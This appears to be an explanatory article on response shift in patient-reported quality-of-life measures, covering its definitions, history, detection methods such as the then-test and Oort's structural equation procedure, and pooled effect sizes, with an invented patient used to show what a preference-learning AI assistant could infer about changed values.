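# When patients reset their values and what assistants should infer from it

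## What is response shift, and which part of it is a change of values?

Response shift is a change in what a person means when they rate their own health or life. Serious illness often causes it, and the person's ratings from before and after the shift then can't be compared directly. Marta, an invented patient, has advanced lung disease. Before the illness, she rated her life 7.6 out of 10. She has since lost most of her mobility but still rates her life 7.6.

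Those two numbers could have quite different explanations. Marta may have started judging her days against those of sicker people on the ward, so that a 7.6 now stands for a worse life than it used to. Or she may now care less about walking and more about her family. The difference matters to anyone helping her choose a treatment, because only a change in what she cares about is a reason to revise their picture of what she wants.

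### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers collect answers like Marta's with patient-reported outcome measures, questionnaires in which patients rate their own health, symptoms or quality of life. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on choosing such measures for trials, distinguishes between the questionnaire, the score it yields and the "concept of interest", which is what a company set out to measure. Response shift researchers call that concept the target construct. In Marta's case, the score is 7.6 and the target construct is her quality of life. Problems arise when the relation between the score and the construct changes.

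*Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) describes three kinds of response shift, and *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. In recalibration, the person's internal standard for the rating changes. Someone rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, then has renal colic, which changes their idea of the worst pain imaginable, and now rates the same back pain 3. In reprioritization, the relative importance of parts of life changes. After a car crash that causes permanent motor deficits, good relationships may come to matter more for a person's quality of life than physical functioning. In reconceptualization, the person redefines what the question is about. Someone who has had a depressive disorder may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health, having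 earlier thought of it as physical.

Real patients describe much the same things. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, reviewed 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods. In one of them, by Beeken and colleagues, 15 stem cell transplant recipients (54%) had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some called theirs "good for their age". Sixteen (57%) said that different things now mattered to them. Work, money, looks and a tidy home had become less important, and family and friends more so. In another study, patients first accepted dialysis in order to stay alive. As their health failed, family support and not being a burden grew more important to them, and some eventually decided that life on dialysis no longer met their own standard and that it was time to die.

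The interviewers had more difficulty with reconceptualization. Beeken's patients struggled to explain whether their definition of quality of life had changed, and Beeken's team found it hard to distinguish reconceptualization from reprioritization. All of this evidence also depends on what patients could remember and put into words, and on how the researchers interpreted their accounts.

### How the definition developed

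The idea of response shift came to medicine from research on organizational change. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski was trying to work out what a difference between two self-reports showed about a management intervention, and he proposed three kinds of change, which Vanier (2021) quotes in the supplement to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. Alpha change is a real change in the person's state, measured on a scale that has stayed fixed. In beta change, the person has recalibrated some of the intervals on the scale. Gamma change is "a major change in the perspective or frame of reference" through which the person sees the whole domain. Golembiewski later insisted that researchers rule out gamma and beta change before they read a difference in scores as alpha change.

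The term comes from education research. George Howard and colleagues introduced it in 1979 after a course meant to make people less dogmatic had apparently backfired. Many participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they and their therapists thought the training had done them good. Howard thought the participants had rated themselves too leniently at first, and that the course had made them aware of their own dogmatism. He therefore had participants rate their earlier selves again at the end, a procedure now known as the then-test. Howard used "response shift" to mean only recalibration.

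Sprangers and Schwartz joined these two lines of work in 1999 to help explain why people with life-threatening diseases often report a stable quality of life. They split gamma change in two, giving a change of priorities its own name. In their model, a health event (the catalyst) sets off mechanisms such as coping or comparison with other patients, which may produce a response shift.

This was circular, as Schwartz herself acknowledged five years later. If reordering one's goals is both a way of coping and a response shift, then cause and effect are the same event. Rapkin and Schwartz, in *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal* (2004), tried to remove the circularity by examining how a person arrives at an answer: which parts of life come to mind, which experiences she samples from them, what standard she holds them to, and how much weight she gives each. They used the term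 response shift only for an unexpected change in ratings that changes in this process can explain.

In 2021, Vanier and colleagues redefined response shift more narrowly, as occurring when change in the target construct does not fully explain the observed change in scores. In statistical terms, the distribution of observed change given target change differs from its distribution given target change *and* other variables, such as how the patient has coped. Suppose we knew exactly how much Marta's quality of life had changed. If hearing how she had adapted would still tell us more about the change in her score, then the link between her quality of life and her score has changed.

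Vanier and colleagues meant this to repair three faults:

- Oort and colleagues had earlier offered two definitions in the same statistical language, one about measuring a construct and one about explaining why the construct itself changes. Few researchers took up the distinction, and it was general enough to let in other kinds of bias. The new definition keeps only the part about measurement.
- Older models tried to explain "change in quality of life" as a single item. The new one places the construct and the questionnaire at each of two points in time, so that researchers can trace what causes what.
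- Older models did not separate quality of life from its score at all, which is odd, given that response shift is a change in the relation between them.

The redefinition also moved recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization from the definition of response shift to the explanation of how it happens. Many researchers still call them kinds of response shift, as Schick-Makaroff and colleagues did in 2026, and the difference matters little.

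The distinction between response shift and adaptation matters more. In *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) give the example of a mindfulness course that helps someone cope with debilitating fatigue. If her fatigue score improves only because the fatigue itself has eased, she has adapted, and there has been no response shift. Patients' own accounts often don't make clear which has happened. Vanier quotes a patient who said, "Things you consider terrible at first don't seem so terrible later on". Someone could say this because their suffering had lessened or because their standards had dropped.

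In *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021), Sébille, Lix and colleagues call a gap between observed and target change a necessary but not sufficient condition for response shift. Other things can cause the same gap, such as a patient wanting to give the answer that sounds right. In 2023, Sprangers and colleagues therefore added to the definition that the gap must come from a change in the meaning of the person's evaluation.

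### Marta's rating, taken apart

A toy model makes the parts visible. It is only an illustration. Suppose Marta's life has two domains, mobility and family, each with a score out of 10 on a scale that stays fixed, and suppose that

rating = (weight of mobility × mobility) + (weight of family × family) + shift of standard.

Before the illness, her mobility is 8 and her family life is 7, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Afterwards, her mobility drops to 3 and her family life rises to 8, with more visits and fewer quarrels.

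| Step | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 | 7.6 |
| New circumstances, old weights | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 | 5.0 |
| New circumstances, new weights | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 | 7.0 |
| The same, with recalibration | 7.0 + 0.6 | 7.6 |

Her changed circumstances lower her rating by 2.6 points. Reprioritization raises it by 2.0 and recalibration by 0.6, so it ends where it began, although nearly everything that determines it has changed.

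These amounts depend on the order of the steps. With her *new* weights, Marta's life before the illness would have scored 7.2 (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 7). The illness therefore lowered her score from 7.2 to 7.0 by her current priorities, which is hardly a loss, but from 7.6 to 5.0 by her earlier ones. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and the model gives no basis for choosing which one is the right description of what happened to her.

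Nobody could work out the parts from Marta's two ratings alone. Unchanged weights and a recalibration of 2.6 would also produce 7.6, and in that case her values would not have changed.

Reconceptualization would change the list of domains. For example, Marta might begin to count religious faith as part of a good life. Numerically, this is the same as raising the weight of faith from zero, which may be one reason interviewers have such trouble telling reconceptualization from reprioritization.

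Rapkin and Schwartz published a fuller version of this arithmetic, in which a person compares each experience with her standard for it, then weights and adds up the differences. Their version doesn't need a separate term for Marta's 0.6. If her standard for mobility drops by three points, and mobility has a weight of 0.2, her rating rises by 0.6.

Some real questionnaires use a weighted sum too. *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* describes one, the SEIQoL-DW, in which patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate each from 0 to 100, and divide a pie chart to show how much each matters. The index is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight. But people do not seem to judge their overall quality of life this way. In *Individual quality of life in patients with multiple myeloma*, the index averaged 71.3 while the same patients' direct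 rating of their quality of life averaged 57.7, and the correlation between the two was moderate (0.52). The toy model is useful for showing how changes can offset each other, but it would be a mistake to use it to infer a real person's weights from her ratings.

### Is a change of priorities a measurement error?

Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, objected that the term covers both sources of measurement error, such as recalibration, and causes of real change in quality of life, such as adapting to a condition. They proposed replacing it with two terms, "recalibration" and "adaptation."

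In *Do not throw out the baby with the bath water*, Sprangers and Schwartz (2010) describe a hypothetical man with paraplegia after an accident, whose quality-of-life score rises over time. They do not doubt that he really feels better. But he now focuses on what he can do, and spirituality, which was irrelevant to him before, has become part of his idea of a good life, so his earlier and later scores don't measure the same thing. Sprangers and Schwartz add that this matters only when someone compares ratings, and that a high score on its own needs no correction.

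Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what researchers take the target construct to be. If it is Marta's quality of life weighted by her old priorities, it fell by 2.6 while her score did not change, and response shift accounts for the whole gap. If it is her quality of life weighted by her priorities at the time, it fell from 7.6 to 7.0, and only the 0.6 of recalibration is response shift. The 2021 definition can be applied to either construct, but the researcher has to choose one first. Vanier and colleagues concede that their approach suits standardized measurement but fits poorly with disabled people's testimony that coping transforms what a good life is.

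For learning what Marta wants, whether her values changed matters more than what the shift is called. Reprioritization changes what she values. Reconceptualization can too, as when she comes to care about her faith, but not if she only puts exhaustion in a different category. Recalibration changes only what her ratings mean.

### What an assistant learns from her answers

Preference learning is any method by which an AI system infers what a user wants from statements, choices or ratings. In the simplest form, the assistant saves a note such as "wants to keep walking for as long as possible" and retrieves it in later conversations, whether or not it still holds. Developers also collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, and use them to fit a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy someone's preferences. They then train the assistant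 to produce what scores highly. The usual methods treat the preferences behind the data as fixed, although some researchers have built reward functions that change over time.

Marta's overall ratings alone would show an assistant no sign of change, but her choices would be more informative. She might, for example, have to choose between two treatments. One involves long stays at a rehabilitation clinic and would leave her mobility at 5 and her family life at 6. The other is at home and would leave them at 3 and 8. With her old weights, the clinic scores higher, by 5.4 to 5.0. With her new ones, home scores higher, by 7.0 to 5.8. Recalibration adds 0.6 to both options, so it cannot affect which she picks. This is a fair argument for learning from choices where possible, but a new choice does not prove that her values have changed, because it can have other causes.

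- A *lasting change* is a change in what Marta values that persists after temporary conditions have cleared. She chooses home in March, and in June, rested and breathing more easily, she chooses it again for the same reasons.
- A *passing state* is a temporary condition such as pain, fear or low mood that alters what she chooses while it lasts. After a night of breathlessness she may refuse the clinic simply because she cannot face the journey.
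- *Answer noise* reflects neither. She taps the wrong button, or the options lie so close together that she could go either way. Under the logistic rule that developers commonly use to model choices, a lead of 5.4 to 5.0 means that she would pick the clinic only about 60% of the time, with no change in her at all.

These categories only partly match response shift. Vanier and colleagues exclude random error, and so answer noise, because response shift is systematic. But response shift can include passing states. One of their examples is the acute shock of narrowly escaping a car accident, which affects how a person fills in a questionnaire straight afterwards. A researcher can thus find a genuine response shift that is gone within the week. Lasting changes, meanwhile, need not be permanent. In a study of people with AIDS that Rapkin and Schwartz describe, patients' goals and concerns kept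 changing during the illness, perhaps up to death.

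## How do researchers detect response shift?

Researchers cannot tell from Marta's two ratings whether her values have changed. Some therefore ask the patient an extra question, such as how she would now rate her earlier self. Others collect answers from many patients and look for changes in how those answers relate to one another.

Sébille and colleagues compared 11 methods and thought it was too early to say which one suits which situation. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, reviewed 173 studies published before May 2023. The then-test (84 studies) and structural equation modelling (56) were by far the most common methods. Only 12 studies used measures that let patients name and weight what matters to them, although these measures bear most directly on a change of values.

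### The then-test

Suppose Marta joins a breathing programme. She rates her health 60 out of 100 at the start and 62 at the end. Her doctor then asks her to rate her starting health again by her present standards, and she says 48.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | 62 − 60 | +2 |
| Estimated recalibration | 48 − 60 | −12 |
| Adjusted change | 62 − 48 | +14 |

The observed change is the sum of the other two. On this reading, the programme helped Marta a good deal, but she also began to judge her own health more strictly, which hid nearly all of the gain.

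This reading is right only if Marta uses the same standards for the 62 and the 48 and accurately remembers how she was at the start. The arithmetic will look the same even if she does neither.

A patient may misremember her earlier health, which researchers call recall bias. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) illustrates this with an invented patient, Bill, who rates his current health 5 out of 10 and his health six months ago 9. He thinks he gave it a 6 at the time, but his doctor's file shows a 3 and a note about how anxious he was, which Bill had forgotten. His health has improved by two points if his current rating is compared with the one on file, but worsened by four if it is compared with the 9 he gives now.

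Marta may also not be remembering at all. People often infer their past state from their present one, using a belief about how they must have changed, which psychologists call an implicit theory of change. She might reason that she is at 62 today after eight weeks of hard work, and that such programmes help, so she was probably around 48 before. This would produce a "recalibration" of −12 even if her standards had never changed. Wanting to justify the effort or please the doctor would also lower her answer. *Assessment of two different types of bias* gives a hint of this in medical students, who rated their earlier skills slightly lower when they could see those ratings beside their present ones, though the effect on their measured progress was very small.

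McPhail and Haines tried to separate recall bias from response shift by also asking patients to recall their original ratings. Their 101 older hospital patients rated their health at 63.2 out of 100 on average soon after admission and 72.5 at discharge. At discharge, they also re-rated their health at admission (the then-test), averaging 45.7, and recalled their original rating as 47.5 on average, almost 16 points too low. Subtracting this error reduced the change patients perceived from 26.7 points to 11.0, close to the observed change of 9.3. McPhail and Haines concluded that recall bias accounted for much of the disagreement between the perceived and observed changes.

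That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The corrected figure is the observed change plus the gap between the recalled answer and the then-test answer. If patients treat the two questions as one and give the same number for both, the gap is zero and the corrected figure equals the observed change, even if their standards have changed. Here the gap was 1.8 points. Sprangers and colleagues also object that a person with a new standard may be unable to recall an answer she gave under the old one, in which case the supposed memory error is itself a result of response shift.

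Researchers can check the assumptions more directly by listening to people while they answer. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud over seven questions before radiotherapy and again at the end of it, typically about six weeks later. At the end, the patients also took the then-test. They changed their standard of comparison between the follow-up question and the then-test in 83 cases, against 70 between baseline and follow-up. If the then-test worked as intended, they would have reasoned much the same way about the follow-up question and the then-test, which they answered in one sitting. One woman rated her present quality of life 3, comparing it with her life before cancer, and minutes later rated her earlier quality of life 7, comparing it with how she was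 now.

Patients' recall was no better. Only 60 of the 162 then-test answers concerned the same period as the baseline answer and described the patient's condition in a similar way. A 78-year-old man, asked about the week before his first interview, talked about the time before his diagnosis. The sample was small and the coding required judgement, but Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues had first taken care to prompt patients' memories, which a postal questionnaire could hardly do.

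The then-test has another problem when it asks about life as a whole. Researchers use it to look for recalibration, but patients look back with their present priorities as well as their present standards. In the toy model, Marta originally rated her life before the illness 7.6. Her new weights lower that score to 7.2 and her new standard adds 0.6, so with perfect recall she would now rate that life 7.8. The then-test therefore puts her recalibration at 0.2 when it is really 0.6, because her change of priorities cancels out 0.4 of it.

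### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people, such as someone who can walk to the shop but has to stop twice for breath. A patient rates this person's health in March and again in September. Because the description stays the same, a different rating suggests that the patient's standard has changed. This method relies less on memory because the patient has the description in front of them for each rating.

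*Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* sets out the two assumptions this inference needs. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the fictional person by the same criteria as themselves. A very conscientious person might violate it by holding her own health to a higher standard than other people's. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone takes the description to stand for the same level of health. When one patient rates the same vignette twice, the corresponding assumption is that the description means the same to her both times.

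Illness makes that doubtful. Before she fell ill, Marta may have had little idea what it is like to stop twice for breath on the way to the shop. If she rates the vignette differently afterwards, she may have learned something about breathlessness without changing her standard. In the pretests described in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) found that people who had never had an impairment had more difficulty putting themselves in the fictional patient's place and tended to use the response categories differently.

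Long vignettes covering every aspect of health confused people, so Topp's team wrote 16 short ones, two for each of eight areas, and matched the fictional patient's sex and diagnosis to the participant's. They stated how long each impairment lasted and described its effect on daily life instead of using words like "severe". Even so, the ratings of patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rose and fell over three to six months with no clear direction, and Topp and colleagues came to doubt that vignettes are suitable for detecting response shift. Korfage, de Koning and Essink-Bot (2007), in *Response shift due to diagnosis and primary treatment of localized prostate cancer*, were more hopeful because they found that men rated the same side effects as less bad after becoming patients.

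Researchers also disagree about which kind of shift vignettes detect. Sébille and colleagues list them as a test of reprioritization, while *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* recommends them particularly for recalibration. Which shift a vignette detects probably depends on how many parts of life it covers. If it describes someone with poor mobility (3) and a good family life (8), Marta would rate that life 5.0 with her old weights and 7.0 with her new ones, even though her standards hadn't changed. Her rating of a vignette about breathlessness alone would depend much less on her weights, so a change in that rating is better evidence of recalibration.

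### Letting patients name and weight what matters

Individualized measures have patients state their priorities directly. In one, the SEIQoL-DW, patients name five areas of life and show the importance of each on a pie chart. In another, the Patient Generated Index, they divide a fixed number of points among the areas they have named. Researchers repeat the exercise later and take a change in the weights as a sign of reprioritization, and a change in the list of areas as a sign of reconceptualization. Neither comparison can detect recalibration.

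*Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* (Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Ahmed and colleagues that used the Patient Generated Index after a stroke. The relative importance of different parts of health changed between stages of recovery. A goal that patient and clinician agreed on in the first weeks could therefore be out of date months later.

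However, the weights must add up to a fixed total, which can make them misleading. Suppose family and mobility each matter 8 to Marta, and her other three areas matter 2, 1 and 1. On the pie chart, family and mobility each get 40%. If mobility then falls from 8 to 3 and nothing else changes, mobility gets 20% and family gets 53%. She appears to care more about her family than she did, although she cares about them exactly as much as before.

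This matters little for choosing between treatments, because only relative weights affect which option ranks highest. It matters more for explaining the change. An assistant that told Marta "your family has become more important to you" would be wrong, and she might well notice.

Changes in the list are harder to interpret. A patient may leave out an area because she forgot it, or because it has improved and no longer worries her. She may say "my grandchildren" one month and "family" the next. Sprangers and colleagues suggest showing patients their earlier list and asking whether it still holds, though they warn that the old list may influence the new answer. A passing mood can also alter the areas and the weights, and they think only an interview can then separate a real change from noise.

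### Asking how the answer came about

Rapkin and Schwartz call the process behind a rating appraisal, and their model defines each kind of response shift as a change in part of that process. Reconceptualization is a change in the frame of reference, meaning the areas of life that a question brings to mind. Recalibration is a change in the standards. Reprioritization covers changes in the weights and in how the person samples experiences from those areas of life. Rapkin and Schwartz point out that a patient who thinks of recent moments of pain may give a different rating from one who thinks of the times when pain stopped her doing something. Marta could therefore give a new answer because different days came to mind, even if her weights and standards had not changed. Rapkin and Schwartz would count this as reprioritization if her way of choosing experiences had changed, but it is very different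 from a change in what she wants out of life.

The QOL Appraisal Profile is designed to measure how patients judge their quality of life. They fill it in straight after an ordinary quality-of-life questionnaire. They describe what quality of life means to them, what their goals are, and which of those goals they had in mind while answering. They also report what period they were thinking about, whom or what they compared themselves with, and why some experiences counted more than others. The baseline interview took 15 to 20 minutes. At follow-up, patients see their earlier answers word for word. They first say whether they have only expressed the same concern in different words, then try to reconcile the old statements with the new.

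Researchers first predict how much each patient's rating should have changed, given her health, treatment and circumstances. Suppose they expect Marta's score to drop by 15 points and it drops by 5. The 10-point gap could have many causes. Researchers then test whether changes in appraisal explain such gaps across the sample. Rapkin and Schwartz define response shift as any part of the gaps that these changes explain.

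Detecting response shift this way depends largely on whether the questionnaire measures appraisal. Sprangers and colleagues doubt that its shorter successors do, because the questions mix up how people judge their lives with how their lives are going. A patient who reports thinking about her health worries may have changed her way of answering, or she may have more to worry about. They also doubt that a single set of questions at the end of a long session can capture how a patient arrived at each of her earlier answers.

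An open interview is more flexible, because interviewers can ask whether a "good day" means something different now, whether some things have become more or less important, and whether the patient would have given the same rating at the time. This can reveal all three kinds of shift in a single person, and it lets patients explain themselves, which a score doesn't. But Beeken's patients had trouble putting such changes into words, and some people will report a change because the interviewer seems to expect one. Sprangers and colleagues recommend starting with open questions and asking patients to explain any inconsistency, since it may be noise or may be the most revealing thing they say.

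Rapkin and Schwartz give the example of a woman in rehabilitation who is frustrated by her slow progress and rates her functioning far below what a performance test shows. Over time her performance improves only a little, but her ratings rise as she adjusts her expectations and begins to take satisfaction in small gains. Researchers can use the test as a fixed point for comparing her ratings and the interview to learn why the two differ, which leaves less room for doubt than using either alone.

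### Oort's procedure

Structural equation modelling is a statistical technique for estimating something nobody can observe directly, such as physical health, from what the answers to several questions have in common. In 2005 Frans Oort worked out how to use it to look for response shift. The method is popular partly because it requires no extra questions, so researchers can apply it to data they already have.

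For each question, the model has one equation at each of the two times. In the notation of *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, slightly simplified, they are:

y₁ = τ₁ + λ₁η₁ + ε₁

y₂ = τ₂ + λ₂η₂ + ε₂

Here y is a patient's answer and η is the target construct. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. The residual ε is the difference between the actual and expected answers. If the question works the same way at both times, then τ₁ = τ₂ and λ₁ = λ₂, and a change in the average answer can come only from a change in the average of η.

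Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain the procedure in four steps:

1. Find a model that fits the answers at both times.
2. Force all the intercepts and loadings to be equal across time. If the fit becomes clearly worse, some kind of shift is likely.
3. Release the intercepts and loadings one at a time to find out which ones have changed.
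4. Compare the averages of η at the two times, with those changes allowed for. The difference is the estimate of "true" change.

| What differs between the two times | How researchers read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The intercept τ | Recalibration | Patients in the same physical health now report less nausea |
| The loading λ, which is never zero | Reprioritization | Anxiety is more closely tied to mental health than before |
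| The loading λ, which is zero at one time only | Reconceptualization | Answers about relations at work begin to reflect physical health |
| The variance of the residual ε | Non-uniform recalibration, a stretching or shrinking of the scale | Answers spread more widely around what η predicts |

In an invented example, a question about walking has an intercept of 60 and a loading of 10. The patients' average physical health falls from 0 to −1, so their average answer should fall from 60 to 50. It falls only to 56, while their answers to the other questions fall as expected. The model can fit these answers if the intercept has risen by 6. The observed change of −4 is then a true change of −10 plus a recalibration of 6.

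But the model cannot show why the intercept rose. Verdam and colleagues give the example of pain ratings that improve more than the other signs of physical health. The equations are the same whether the patients got used to their pain, which would be recalibration, or took painkillers, which would ease the pain itself without changing the patients' standards.

A changed loading is even weaker evidence of a change in values. A loading is a slope that describes how far apart two patients' answers tend to be if their levels of η differ by one unit. Researchers call a change in it "reprioritization", although it doesn't come from asking patients what matters to them. Anxiety could become a better indicator of patients' mental health without any of them caring more about being free of anxiety.

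The slope can also change because people use the scale differently. Suppose patients start giving more extreme answers, so that each answer is 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 50 as before. A 60 becomes a 65, and a 40 becomes a 35. A loading of 10 becomes 15, though nobody's priorities have changed. The residuals also spread out, which may help researchers detect the stretching, but Sébille and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake this kind of recalibration for reprioritization, and vice versa.

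Oort's equations also reverse the direction of the toy model. In Marta's case, mobility and family life *make up* her quality of life, and the weights are how much each contributes. In Oort's model, the answers *reflect* an underlying state, as a cough and a fever reflect an infection. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* is about this difficulty, since the procedure requires indicators that reflect an underlying state. If the parts of life make up the whole, it is hard to see why a loading should correspond to a priority.

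The procedure also cannot detect when patients relax their standards on every question at once, in proportion to the loadings, because their answers look exactly as they would if η had improved. Researchers therefore have to assume that standards have shifted on only a minority of questions. A general relaxation of standards, which one might expect in people adjusting to a grave illness, could be mistaken for better health.

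The result of the search in step 3 may also depend on the order in which the researcher releases intercepts. Releasing the one for "family relations" may improve the fit just as much as releasing the one for "friendships", and once the researcher has released one, the other may no longer need releasing. Verdam and colleagues advise trying several orders and seeing which shifts keep turning up. They acknowledge that the choice takes judgement, and that two competent researchers may find different shifts in the same answers.

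For these reasons, Sprangers and colleagues hold that no existing quantitative method is enough, without further evidence, to show that its result comes from a change of meaning. They recommend also interviewing at least some of the patients.

### Regression and relative importance

Other statistical methods rank areas of life, such as pain and social life, by their ability to predict something else. Relative importance analysis ranks them by how well each one distinguishes two groups, such as patients with active and inactive disease. Random forest regression, which averages many decision trees, ranks them by how well each one predicts patients' overall quality of life. Researchers interpret a change in either ranking over time as reprioritization.

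"Importance" in these methods means usefulness for prediction, which can be very different from importance to the patient. If nearly everyone in a study has a devoted family, the family scores hardly vary, so they can't help predict who is content. Family would rank near the bottom even if every patient put it first.

Researchers also use two other methods to look for ratings that do not fit the patient's condition. A classification tree splits patients into groups by their clinical course and identifies those whose scores moved in the opposite direction to their health, such as people who got sicker but rated themselves higher. With growth mixture models, which need at least three sets of ratings, researchers predict each patient's score each time, then group patients by how the gap between the predicted and actual scores changes. A gap that develops over several months may be response shift,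 but it could also be a sign of cognitive impairment or a poor prediction.

Nearly all the group methods, including the then-test and Oort's procedure, also assume that most people in the group or subgroup shift in the same direction. If half the patients become stricter by 10 points and the other half more lenient by 10, the average shift is zero.

### What a conversational assistant could borrow

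That last assumption is a serious obstacle for an assistant that talks to one person. With only two sets of answers from Marta, the assistant cannot estimate a slope, so it has no loadings to compare. A developer could fit Oort's model to the answers of thousands of users, but the result would describe those users as a group. It might be a reason to ask Marta whether her priorities had changed, but not evidence that they had.

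Sprangers and colleagues list four methods that can distinguish individuals who have shifted from those who have not: interviews, individualized measures, classification trees and growth mixture models. The last two do this by comparing each patient with many others. Recent work still largely uses statistics to study groups and interviews to study individuals. *Resilience across time* (2026) applies a version of Oort's four steps to single questionnaire items, but still analyzes a sample of students as a group. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues look to interviews for the differences between individuals that group averages hide.

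An assistant can borrow mostly questions from these methods. It could ask Marta to rate her earlier condition again, as in the then-test. It would have an advantage if it had kept what she said at the time as well as the number she gave. Bill remembered his anxiety only when the doctor read out the notes, and he then began to wonder whether he was better after all. But reading out old notes can also change the answer, so the assistant would do better to get Marta's unprompted view first.

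Direct weighting is closer to what the assistant needs. Marta could name the things that matter most to her, divide 100 points among them, and say some weeks later whether the list and the points still seem right. If she moves points from mobility to family, that change is relevant to the choice between the rehabilitation clinic and treatment at home, whereas another score of 7.6 would not be. The weights are still only her own report of what she cares about on one day.

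The easiest question for an assistant to borrow is what Marta was comparing herself with. If she says "the others on the ward", her higher rating may come from a lower standard, and her stored preferences may need no revision. If she says she has stopped minding about the stairs because her grandchildren now come to her, the assistant has some reason to think her priorities have changed. Sawatzky and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask how the patient's thinking has changed and what she would do differently now. The second question is particularly useful to an assistant because it is about choices and doesn't depend on how Marta uses a scale.

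Wording matters because asking "Have your priorities changed?" encourages people to say yes, especially if they want to be helpful. Marta can come up with a plausible story about how she has changed as easily as anyone else. Even an honest, careful answer may reflect a bad night, so the assistant would have to ask again on a better day.

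## How large is response shift, and do patients really adapt?

In the toy model, Marta's recalibration was 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Real shifts seem to be about that size on average, but how often researchers find one depends heavily on the method they use.

Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024) give the most comprehensive estimate in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, which pooled 5,597 effects from 171 studies. Each effect is one test for one kind of shift in one part of a questionnaire, such as whether a group of patients had recalibrated their pain ratings. The original researchers reported a shift in 812 of these tests (14.5%). After adjusting for the many tests that used the same patients, Sawatzky and colleagues estimated the average probability of detecting a shift at 0.20.

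That is the share of tests that detected a shift. It does not mean that one patient in five changes. Most of the tests compare group averages, so a detected shift could come from a small change in every patient or a large change in a few.

The analysis found recalibration about twice as often (0.29) as reprioritization and reconceptualization combined (0.14). The lower figure does not show that patients' values rarely change. The then-test looks only for recalibration, so at least four-fifths of the tests for the other two kinds must have used structural equation modelling or other latent-variable methods. In those methods, a changed loading is only weak evidence of a changed priority.

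### Why the method matters so much

| Method | Tests | Samples of patients | Probability of detection (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable methods | 4,245 | 81 | 0.14 (0.11–0.21) |
| Then-test | 708 | 94 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Other methods, including individualized measures | 152 | 31 | 0.44 (0.27–0.64) |
| Regression methods | 492 | 31 | 0.50 (0.33–0.71) |

The choice of method accounted for more of the explained variation between tests than any other factor. The patients' diagnoses and treatments explained almost none of the variation between samples, which surprised Sawatzky and colleagues. A detection rate therefore reflects the researchers' methods at least as much as it reflects the patients.

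Sawatzky and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap between the then-test and latent-variable methods. Oort's procedure starts with an overall test, which guards against false positives, whereas researchers using the then-test usually check each part of the questionnaire separately. But this can explain only part of the gap. If each check has a 5% risk of a false positive, chance adds at most five percentage points to the detection rate, and the gap is sixteen points. Researchers also apply latent-variable methods to existing data collected for other purposes. Across all methods, the probability of detection was 0.17 in such secondary analyses and 0.27 when the analysis was planned from the start.

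Another likely reason is that the then-test picks up faulty memory as well as recalibration, which would raise its detection rate even when researchers correct carefully for chance. Sawatzky and colleagues acknowledge that none of these reasons explains the high rate for regression methods.

The detection rate also depends on how many tests researchers run. Latent-variable studies ran about 52 tests per sample, while then-test studies ran fewer than 8. If patients recalibrate their answers to only two questions, both about fatigue, researchers who test just those two will report a detection rate of 100%. Researchers who test the same patients on fifty questions, including those two, will report 4%.

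### Why absolute values hide direction

Sawatzky and colleagues were able to calculate the size of 769 effects. The average was 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34). If patients' ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.6 points, the same as Marta's recalibration. By the usual conventions the effect is small to moderate, but so are most differences found with patient-reported outcome measures. A shift of this size could therefore hide a treatment's benefit or create the appearance of one.

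We can learn little about changes in values from the average. Only 37 of the 769 effects concerned reprioritization or reconceptualization, and their average size was lower, at 0.22. Most of the effect sizes come from the then-test, because researchers had published enough information to calculate them for 90% of then-test effects but only about 3% of those from structural equation modelling.

The figure of 0.30 is also an average of absolute values. Sawatzky and colleagues had good reason to drop the minus signs, because a plus sign can mean different things in different studies. Some studies follow patients who are recovering and others follow patients who are declining, and some questionnaires give high scores for good health and others for bad symptoms. But if one group becomes more lenient by 0.30 and another stricter by 0.30, the average absolute shift is still 0.30, so the pooled figure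 doesn't show whether illness generally makes people easier or harder to satisfy.

Dropping the signs also keeps chance errors from averaging out to zero. If 50 patients took the then-test and none of them had shifted, the measured effect would still typically be about 0.11 above or below zero, or about 0.05 with 250 patients. Chance therefore probably accounts for some of the 0.30, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

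The effects were larger in studies lasting more than a year (0.45) than in those lasting under a month (0.27), as we would expect if people change gradually. However, most of the differences between groups of studies were small, with overlapping confidence intervals. Sawatzky and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the studies because they thought the field had no agreed standard for doing so.

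### What patients describe in interviews

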